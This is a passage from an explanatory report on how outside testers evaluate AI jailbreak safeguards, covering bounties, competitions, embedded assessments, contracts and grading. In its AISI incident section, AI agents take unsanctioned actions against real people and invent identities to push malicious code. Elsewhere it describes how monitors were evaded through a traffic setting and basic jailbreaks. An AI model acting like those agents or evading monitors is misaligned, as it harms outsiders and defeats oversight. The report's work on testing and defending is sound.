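In Cunningham and colleagues' study, anyone who relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the defence. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the third version without finding a universal jailbreak that gave full detail. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

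Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' own reports, which they warn may make the total too high. A useful report therefore also gives the hours of the most active participants, their experience and the tools they used.

A crowd still has the clear advantage of including people the developer would never have thought to hire. The February demonstration produced a universal jailbreak within a week. So a jailbreak found by a crowd is as informative as one found by specialists, but a crowd's failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the defences work.

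### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI set testers a narrower task. It offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept those prizes but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation.

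In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme under a confidentiality agreement and doubled the top reward to $50,000. From the end of that month, the programme covered only GPT-5.6.

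Requiring a single prompt excludes many attacks that would work in practice. A criminal can reword a method for each question, but a tester who did this under OpenAI's rules would earn only a smaller award, at the company's discretion. Such methods may still exist even if nobody claims the top prize. The condition about moderation is more realistic, since real attackers face account bans.

The announcements give the terms but no results, so they do not show how many people took part or how close anyone came to succeeding. The larger reward is not evidence of a stronger defence, since a company may raise a prize to attract better attackers.

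### An open competition

In spring 2025, Gray Swan and AISI held a competition that tested 22 models at once. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts between 8 March and 6 April, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Of the thousands of participants, 161 shared the $171,800 prize pool.

AISI was the contest's main sponsor. It helped to calibrate the automated grader and handled every appeal that needed a human decision, while its American counterpart served as co-judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors, so some of the companies whose models were being tested helped to pay for the contest. The organisers kept the models anonymous while it ran, which made it harder for participants to favour or target a particular company.

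Every model failed many times on every type of task. The attack success rate ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. These rates help compare models, but they depend on who chose to attack which model and how persistently. OpenAI's o3 was added late and tested in about 14,000 chats, while several others were tested in more than 100,000. The published ranking left seven models anonymous at their developers' request, so readers cannot use their results.

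Skill was spread as unevenly as in the bounties. The top ten participants together made 8,955 unique breaks, about 14% of all successes.

The competition provides little evidence of how well models resist requests for help with weapons. Its 44 target behaviours came from four areas: leaking confidential information, pursuing goals that conflict with safety rules, giving information that the agent's instructions forbid, and using tools for forbidden actions. Doing a student's homework could count as a failure if the instructions ruled it out. Some tasks used indirect prompt injections instead of jailbreaks. A model could do well in this contest and still give detailed help with a biological weapon, or do badly and still refuse such help.

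### Uninvited tests

An uninvited tester can start without the developer's permission and faces the same safeguards a criminal would. FAR.AI tested commercial models this way for its leaderboard. The developer cannot choose the attacks or veto the results, but the tester cannot see the filters' scores and may lose their account partway through.

It can also be hard to prove that an attack worked. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's cyber restrictions soon after its launch. Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek journalist Kovacs, the company examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

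The first of those errors would be easy to make. Anthropic explains in its system card for Fable 5 that when the classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A tester could mistake that answer for a break in Fable 5's defence. Anthropic can check this in its logs, but outsiders don't have them, so they can't check the company's verdict.

Anthropic has made its grading somewhat more predictable with its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It proposes to score each finding on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it, though the level could still be too low if they score the finding too low on those four criteria.

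### Assessments inside the developer's offices

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some safeguards are hard to judge from outside. It recommends that independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access and usually work on the developer's premises, just as inspectors of banks and nuclear plants already work on site.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor the AI agents that work inside the company. The system covered only traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and missed the helper agents that other agents start. A user could change one setting to make an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. Basic jailbreaks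 also reliably fooled the monitors, even after a warning about the attack.

METR called the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for working on site, but the pilot did not test the filters that customers face. METR also does not say in its account whether anyone reviewed the monitors' warnings in time.

The same access could add a lot to a test of a jailbreak defence. In the case of the user with forty blocked requests for the cake recipe, an outside tester sees only the refusals. An embedded tester could follow the requests through the company's systems and find out whether anyone reviewed the account, how long that took and whether some route to the model bypassed the filters. They could also question the engineers and try a proposed repair under realistic conditions.

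Access of this kind can also expose a misleading statistic. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. An evaluator who had seen only the percentage would have had little reason to check whether those tests were monitored.

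METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, later investigated that incident at OpenAI. They had planned two days on site and needed six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage credits. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

Embedded work has other drawbacks. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets, and developers must take time to vet and supervise them. Few organisations can do the work, so it may take staff away from pre-release testing. The findings also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months.

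In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. The METR pilot and the Hugging Face investigation preceded these pledges, so neither is evidence that the companies have kept them. Published reports from evaluators who chose their own questions would be better evidence.

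### Matching the form to the question

The forms of testing work best together, because a team that is good at finding difficult attacks may be poorly placed to check who reads the alarms.

| Question | Form that answers it best | What to check before relying on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can skilled attackers find a universal jailbreak before release? | Government institute or hired specialists | Time allowed, safeguards switched on, freedom to publish |
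| Have the experts overlooked an attack? | Bounty | Hours per person, participants' skill, rule for winning |
| How do many models compare on the same tasks? | Open competition | Whether the tasks match the risk, and the attempts per model |
| Can an ordinary customer break the product on sale? | Uninvited test | Which model answered, and whether an expert judged the harm |
| Do the filters cover all traffic, and does anyone act on warnings? | Embedded assessment | Which systems and records the assessor could examine |
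| Does the defence hold as the developer keeps changing it? | Permanent bounty, with continuous embedded assessment | Whether skilled people are still testing the current version |

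## Agreeing access, contract and security

Bounty participants accept terms the developer has already written, and uninvited testers depend on whatever safe harbour it offers, but a government institute or a hired team can negotiate. It makes sense to negotiate access first, because the more a developer shows the testers, the more secrecy and security it will want.

### Levels of access

A tester's access can range from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A tester may have several kinds of access at once, and each helps answer a different question.

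| Access | What the tester can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a customer can break the product on sale | Which layer blocked a failed attack, and how close the attack came |
| Exemption from bans | Whether any attack gets through, given enough attempts | Whether the company would have banned a real attacker first |
| Visible filter decisions or scores | Which layer stopped an attempt, and which changes to the attack help | How long someone without this information would need |
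| A version without safeguards | How good a harmful answer the model can give | Whether anyone can get that answer from the defended product |
| Design documents | Where the defence has gaps, such as a route that no filter covers | Whether an attacker would find the gap |
| Weights | What someone with a copy of the model could do | How well the company's filters protect the product |

A version without safeguards, often called a helpful-only model, also helps testers judge whether an attack has worked. If a disguised request for the lemon cake recipe gets an answer that mentions flour, lemons and a hot oven, a tester might count it as a jailbreak. A tester who has seen the unprotected model's full recipe would know that most of it is missing. Anthropic gave government testers a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target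 and then adapt it to stronger defences.

Giving testers the weights matters less when customers can reach a model only through the company's servers. Davies points out that attackers who hold the weights can remove any guardrails. Testing with the weights therefore helps show what would happen if they were stolen or openly released, but testers learn little from it about filters that run outside the model.

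There are no agreed names for these levels. A report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, uses three broad ones (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and sees the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and full design documents. The scheme covers all kinds of model evaluation and has no separate level for exemption from bans, without which a jailbreak test may be unable to continue.

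Hurel and colleagues also note that the EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", although nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. An agreement is safer if it lists every account, model version and document the tester will receive.

Some evaluators want much more than black-box access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares most black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for covert pursuit of the wrong goals, argues that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. These arguments are weaker for jailbreak defences, because most real attackers have only black-box access and a working jailbreak is direct evidence of a weakness. Deeper access mainly saves time here.

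### Why testers with more access find weaknesses faster

Suppose one in 100 disguises gets a cake request past the input filter and, independently, one in 100 gets the answer past the output filter. A tester who sees only whether the whole attempt worked will need about 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts on average. A tester who can see which filter blocked the attempt can find a way past the input filter in about 100 attempts, then keep that part of the disguise and vary the rest until the answer gets past the output filter, for a total of about 200. Real disguises can't be split this cleanly into a part for each filter, so the reduction will usually be smaller.

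Scores help testers even when there is only one filter. If a change of wording lowers the filter's score for a request from 0.98 to 0.70, the tester knows to continue in that direction. An ordinary user would see the same refusal both times. Anthropic gave the government testers such scores, and OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse.

A break found with this help is still a real weakness, because the same attack may work for someone who has never seen a score, and another attacker could find it by luck. But the time the testers took is a poor guide to how long a criminal would need. If the testers find no break, their extra access makes the evidence for the defences stronger, because they failed despite having advantages that an attacker would lack.

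The test report therefore has to list those advantages. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) lists the ones AISI had when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards: non-public tools, details of the safeguards' design and an exemption from bans. OpenAI concludes that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to find. This is plausible, but OpenAI benefits from the conclusion and gives no measurement of the difference.

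Testers can partly measure how much the company's full safeguards, including account closures, would hinder a real attacker. After finding an attack, they can repeat it from a new, ordinary account with every safeguard switched on, and count how many blocked requests they needed to develop it. If that took 2,000 blocked requests and the company closes an account after 40, an attacker would have needed about 50 accounts. This might stop a lone amateur, but an organised group could probably manage it unless the company noticed that the accounts were connected.

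### How the institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI and CAISI's work with the two companies is a practical example of deep access. It grew out of agreements that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made with both companies in 2024. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said at the time that the institute would collaborate closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. Both companies published accounts of the work on 12 September 2025.

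| | OpenAI with AISI | Anthropic with AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Models and prototypes | Unreleased safeguards and helpful-only models | Unreleased safeguards and models with different levels of protection |
| View of the defence | The reasoning of the monitor models | Live classifier scores |
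| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, and detailed content rules with examples of prohibited requests |
| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact in critical phases |

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the defence, and AISI attacked again. This cycle continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that AISI could test parts of the system separately, and it built special configurations based on what AISI had already found.

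In response to the results, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and gave some classifiers more training. It also tested its monitors on universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against them, to measure whether the monitors were improving. That is a good way to check a repair, but it doesn't show how the monitors would handle new attacks.

At Anthropic, the government testers found that inserting false statements into a text could make early versions of the classifiers misclassify it. Other attacks disguised harmful text or broke it up so that the filters failed to detect it. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a problem so broad that Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into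 an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account.

In July 2025, CAISI did a different kind of test for OpenAI, looking for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and websites on a user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws but at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This was a product security test and provides little evidence about jailbreaks, but it shows the value of extra time, since CAISI could easily have stopped after its first assessment.

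All these accounts come from organisations describing their own work, which each has reasons to present favourably. OpenAI's post is the public source for AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and safeguard details, but refers readers to them for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same.

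Neither company published attack success rates for the jailbreaks. Their accounts are good evidence that the testers found real weaknesses, because companies have little reason to invent their own failures. The accounts are weaker evidence of how strong the defences were at the end of testing.

The arrangements have since spread. AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes safeguard testing, and in July it described early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. CAISI tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards that summer. When CAISI extended its voluntary testing to more developers in 2026, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the standards CAISI would use were still unclear. A new participant would therefore be wise to specify the testing standard in its own agreement.

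### What the contract has to settle

OpenAI's repeated repairs improved the defence, but they also meant that AISI was testing a defence that kept changing. Suppose 60 of 100 attacks get the cake recipe in the first week. The developer then changes the filter, and 10 of 100 succeed in the second week. The combined success rate is 35%, which isn't accurate for either version.

A contract can require the developer to keep the whole defence unchanged during each round of testing. This has to cover the main model, the filters, the scores at which they block a message, the hidden instructions given to the model and the rules for banning accounts. If the developer wants to fix weaknesses along the way, each version can have its own round and result, with a final round on the version that will go on sale.

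Sometimes a developer has to change its defences before a testing round ends, for instance when a tester finds a dangerous hole in a product that is already public. The contract should require the developer to tell the tester promptly what changed and when, so that the tester can rerun the affected attacks. Otherwise, the tester may mistake a repair for a failure of their own method, or count attempts against two versions as if they were all against one.

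The testing period should start on the day the tester's access works. Otherwise, a team with a four-week contract that spends the first week waiting for accounts has only three weeks to test. The contract can add days to make up for faults and changes on the developer's side. It should also leave time for analysis after the attacks end, or the tester may have to write the report on the day of the launch.

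OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result is a good minimum, but a hired team may still hope for another contract and worry that an unwelcome finding will lose it the work. A fixed fee for several rounds, agreed in advance, reduces that worry. The tester should disclose the fee and any free use of the model. Bounties do pay by result, but they reward people for finding failures, so they encourage scrutiny. However, they pay nothing for a careful search that finds no break.

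#### Confidentiality and publication

OpenAI publishes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One makes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof" confidential, and another does the same for the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research, but must submit it "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

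A further excerpt is less restrictive. It lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers include results from a publicly released version in non-commercial publications without OpenAI's approval. That permission doesn't cover versions that OpenAI never released, which matters for a safeguard test because the testers may have attacked a prototype or a version with some protections switched off. If OpenAI releases a different version, the results from the prototype can remain confidential.

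OpenAI says the assessors METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation company, have published after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The approval rule therefore doesn't prevent all publication, but these examples don't establish whether OpenAI has ever refused approval or asked for a conclusion to be softened. The excerpt on research publications sets no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing.

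A right to correct facts would be narrower. The developer could have ten working days, for example, to point out errors and ask the tester to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The tester would correct any errors but still decide the conclusions, and the developer could publish a reply if it disagreed. The tester would note in the report anything removed at the developer's request.

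While an attack still works, there is a good case for the confidentiality agreements in both companies' biology bounties. A company may hardly know the people it admits to a bounty, and letting them publish immediately would put pressure on it to rush a repair.

The case against confidentiality agreements gets stronger over time. Other companies' models may share a weakness, but the person who found it can't warn those companies. If everything stays secret, the public also can't tell a bounty that found nothing from one that found ten universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's HackerOne scheme for cyber jailbreaks requires no confidentiality agreement, so at least one company considers it unnecessary for some dangerous subjects. Permanent secrecy about whether breaks were found, and how many, is hard to justify. A better agreement would keep the method secret until the weakness is fixed or a set deadline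 passes, and would let participants say that they found a break.

The right to publish also needs to cover tests that find no jailbreak. At a minimum, a tester should be free to publish the dates, the version tested, the access given, the hours spent and the number of attacks that met the rule for success. Neither company explained in September 2025 what the institutes were allowed to publish about the joint work, so readers can't tell whether the institutes chose to leave out the missing figures or weren't allowed to publish them.

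### Keeping access and results safe

By the end of a successful test, an outside team may hold login details for a helpful-only model, a set of working attacks and some dangerous answers.

Hurel and colleagues assessed the risks of such access with 39 experts, mainly in workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. The study considers seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work has ended, but it doesn't cover access by government regulators. The risk ratings are expert judgements, and the authors say some of the threats are hypothetical.

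The study rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove the model's safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. It rates sending queries and holding evaluation results among the least risky kinds overall, but it rates the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high. That rating seems right for a jailbreak test, because the results may include instructions for defeating a defence that is still in use.

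Outside access has led to at least one well-known leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of the study's other examples don't involve outside evaluators, so they don't show how often evaluators cause a breach.

The recommended protections are mostly standard computer security measures. Testers log in with hardware keys, receive only the access they need and lose it automatically on an agreed date. Developers can keep sensitive models in an environment that blocks file exports. Before access begins, someone checks the tester's security, and both sides agree how to report a breach. Under the study's recommendations, developers are responsible for the technical measures, and both sides share responsibility for nearly all the rest.

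Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log sessions and review query patterns to help detect theft, but these two measures can cause trouble in a jailbreak test because the logs also contain unfinished attacks. If the staff who build the safeguards read the logs during the test, they can block an attack before the tester has completed it. The contract could restrict the logs to a separate security team until the round ends. OpenAI says it offers some assessors zero data retention where they need it, which avoids the problem but leaves the developer with less evidence if someone misuses the access.

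The contract may also require the tester to destroy data. Deleting dangerous answers reduces the risk of a leak, but deleting everything would leave the tester unable to defend the findings. A reasonable compromise is to keep redacted transcripts, scores and version numbers, and to store the few unredacted answers that the findings depend on securely until a set deletion date.

RUSI also recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should therefore be able to name the risk and explain why protections of this kind would not be enough.

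#### AISI's security incident

Testers may also have to protect other people from the model. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened during a test of cyber capabilities, not safeguards. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out how much the models could do.

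The task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents instead took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting real-world harm.

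The agents reached the internet through a connection AISI had given them, not by breaking out of their test environment. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the traffic only after the agents had acted. In some runs, a faulty task description had also led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

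AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is adding live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the agreed scope, finer controls on its simulated networks, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

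Many jailbreak tests produce only text, so an incident of this kind could happen only when testers attack an agent that can browse the web or run code, especially if they use a version without safeguards. The contract for a test of such an agent should specify which tools the agent may use, which websites it can reach and who can stop a run.

### Checklist of terms

| Term | What to agree in writing | Warning sign that it is missing |
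|---|---|---|
| Access | A list of accounts, model versions, scores and documents | The report mentions "full" or "sufficient" access without details |
| Comparison with a real attacker | The tester's advantages, and a repeat of each break from an ordinary account | The report gives the time to a break but not what the testers could see |
| Frozen defence | Version numbers for the model, filters and account rules | The results have dates but no versions |
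| Changes during the test | Prompt notice, and time to rerun attacks | An attack stops working and the tester doesn't know why |
| Time | Working days from the first day of working access, with extensions for faults | The test ends on the launch date however late it began |
| Payment | A disclosed fee that doesn't depend on the result | The tester gets a bonus, or further work, only after a good result |
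| Protection for the tester | No bans or legal action for work within the agreed scope | The ordinary usage policy still applies to the test |
| Confidentiality | A list of what is secret, with an end date | The tester may not even say that the test took place |
| Corrections | A deadline for factual errors, with the tester deciding the conclusions | The developer must approve the report |
| Publication | Basic facts that the tester may publish whatever the result | Only the developer's summary is public |
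| Logs and records | Who may read the logs, and what the tester may keep | The safeguard team can watch attacks develop, or the tester must delete everything |
| Account security | Named users, hardware keys and automatic expiry | A login still works after the tester has left |
| Dangerous material | Secure storage, a short list of readers and a deletion date | Transcripts circulate by email |
| Tools and internet | Permitted tools and sites, live monitoring and someone who can stop a run | Nobody looks at an agent's actions until the run is over |
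| Incidents | Contacts on both sides and a deadline for reporting | The two sides start looking for the right contact after a breach |

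## Setting the harmful requests and the rule for success

Besides access and publication, the developer and the testers need to agree on what would count as a failure of the defence. Nobody can test a claim such as "our model is robust to jailbreaks", because it doesn't specify the harm, attacker, product or amount of effort it covers. The developer can still call the defence robust after a tester breaks it in 300 hours, or cite as proof that another tester gave up after three.

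### Turning a claim into a test

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI suggests deriving the requirements from the company's existing rules. If the usage policy forbids customers from obtaining the lemon cake recipe, the requirement is that the safeguards stop them. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.

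A requirement in this form is still too absolute, because one success by anyone, after any amount of work, would violate it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) limit both the attacker and the harm considered in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Their example covers attackers who have little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer claims only that the safeguards keep the expected harm from such people below a threshold.

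With limits like these, a claim about the cake might read: "A beginner with an ordinary account, $30,000 and 100 hours cannot get the product on sale on 1 March to answer more than five of eight questions about the cake with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives." An outside team could prove this false, and readers can see that it doesn't cover professional bakers or a special version for vetted customers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, since the safeguards may differ between platforms and customers.

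Clymer and colleagues measure effort in hours. For each tester, they plot the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. Testers keep their accounts throughout, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their hours the time a real attacker would have needed to open a new account. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If a new account takes six hours and an attacker would have lost 50 accounts, the developer adds 300 hours.

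The next step is to estimate how much this delay reduces the harm. Suppose a novice can usefully make ten requests a day, so 100 answers from an unprotected model take ten days. If getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days of work, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. In general:

chance with safeguards after (r ÷ Q + E) days = chance without safeguards after r ÷ Q days

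Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number per day and E is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The expected harm per year is then:

expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long attackers persist. If almost all give up within a month, a 40-day delay prevents most of the harm the model would add. The developer calculates the harm the model adds despite its safeguards by subtracting the harm it would expect if the model did not exist.

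Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people will try and how long they will persist, so a precise-looking result deserves little trust. The method also suits harms that require a slow project better than harms that take only a few answers, because the developer may have no time to react to a new jailbreak when a few answers are enough.

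AISI's last step is to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but the developer and the red team should write down the threshold before the first attack. Otherwise, a developer that sees an attack get answers to six of the eight questions can decide that it needed seven to count as serious.

### Choosing the requests

A request belongs in the test if the answer itself is harmful, whatever the user says about their intentions. The answer to "I want to ruin my rival's bakery. At what temperature does butter melt?" is harmless, even though the request sounds malicious, and the user could have left out the first sentence. An innocent-sounding question can also produce harmful information. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers word their requests however they like and grade only the information they obtain.

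Subject experts have to check that the answers would be harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined 160 prompts that another team had written as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The original team had reported attack success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models in this category and treated these rates as a sign of weakness. Many of the successes may have been answers that OpenAI would have allowed.

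Sending each request without any attack would have revealed the problem. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts succeeded that way. A request that the defended product answers without an attack can't measure how well the defence resists jailbreaks. It may still reveal a gap in the safeguards, so the tester should report it separately.

The tester also has to confirm that an unprotected version of the model can answer the request. If it can't, every attack will fail even if the defence doesn't work, and the tester will wrongly credit the defence for those failures.

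The list should resemble what an attacker would ask. Clymer and colleagues recommend covering each stage of the project in realistic proportions. For the cake, that means asking about ingredients, mixing, baking and repairs, rather than mostly about flour. Where a domain has too many routes to harm to cover, they suggest choosing requests that should be especially easy to get answered, such as those close to innocent uses. This assumes that attackers who can't get these requests answered probably can't get harder ones answered either, and the developer needs experiments or expert judgement to support that assumption.

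Sometimes the real questions are too dangerous to show to the testers. A developer can substitute milder ones if it shows that its safeguards refuse them just as firmly. If the filter was trained mostly on the real questions, testing it with the milder ones will make the defence look too weak. The defence will look too strong if the developer trained the filter more heavily on the milder questions.

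The people who build the safeguards should not see the requests in advance, because they could tune the defence to those eight requests and leave the rest of the subject unprotected. Once the developer's staff have seen a set of requests in the logs, the tester needs new ones for the next round.

### Scoring answers against an unprotected model

In the bounty rounds for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an attack was high-risk if more than five of its eight answers were at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. To measure detail, Anthropic had models without safeguards answer each question. AI models then turned these answers into a rubric listing the important information, and an AI grader checked each submitted answer against it several times.

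The choice of threshold can decide the verdict. Suppose one attack produces these scores for the lemon cake:

| Question | Unprotected model | Attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients and quantities | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Mixing | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Oven temperature and time | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Lemon syrup | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Icing | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Why the sponge sank | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Adjusting the recipe for a larger tin | 8 | 3 | 38% |
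| Storage | 5 | 4 | 80% |

At Anthropic's threshold of half the score, the attack passes on seven questions and counts as high-risk. It passes on five at 55% and four at 75%, so the same transcripts would not show a high-risk vulnerability at either threshold. If the rule requires all eight answers to reach half the score, the attack fails because of the question about the larger tin. A developer could then truthfully report "no universal jailbreak", even though the attacker has enough information to bake a decent cake.

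A report should give the score for every question so that readers can apply their own threshold. Experts should also mark the items that an attacker can't do without, because an answer with nine of ten items scores 90% even if the missing one is essential.

A threshold relative to the unprotected model also shifts as models improve. If the threshold is 50% of the detail the unprotected model would give, an attack on a new model could fall below it and still reveal more than a successful attack on an older one. For dangerous subjects, experts could add a fixed standard based on what a novice would need to know.

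Clymer and colleagues consider it most realistic to keep the correct answers secret and penalise testers for every wrong submission, because a real attacker would waste time on a bad recipe. But testers learn the answers over repeated rounds, and may find the answers to substitute questions online. The developer can instead reveal the answers from the start, which makes the test harder for the defence to pass. The developer then has to stop testers from pasting an answer into the chat and asking the model to repeat it.

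### Errors in grading

AI graders are cheap and fast, but they make systematic mistakes. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic warned that they can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers and models from their own developer, according to Business Standard. A grader may also rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains the dangerous instructions.

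Testers usually check an AI grader against people. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with those of human annotators on 100 randomly chosen responses and found 97% agreement. That is encouraging, but high agreement can hide serious errors when successful attacks are rare. If only five of 100 answers contain the cake recipe and the grader misses three of them, it still agrees with the humans 97% of the time.

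A report needs to give the grader's false negative rate (the share of real successes it misses) and its false positive rate (the share of failed attacks it counts as successes). *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, checks AI graders for both kinds of error.

False negatives make a defence look stronger than it is, especially under a strict rule for universal jailbreaks. Suppose an attack gets good answers to all eight cake questions, and the grader misses each one with a probability of 20%. If its errors are independent, the grader will recognise all eight only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time. A rule requiring eight passes would therefore miss this universal jailbreak in about five tests out of six, while a rule requiring more than five would still catch it about 80% of the time.

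Errors can also create a difference between two models that are equally safe. The expected result is:

observed success rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here c is the share of real successes the grader catches, and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But the observed success rates are 46% and 60%, because c and f are 76% and 16% for the first model and 90% and 30% for the second.

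If the tester knows c and f, they can calculate the true rate as (observed rate − f) ÷ (c − f), which gives 50% for both models. The tester has to measure c and f separately for each model and type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made this error with other models. Attacks that use strings of gibberish can also produce meaningless answers that a grader counts as successes.

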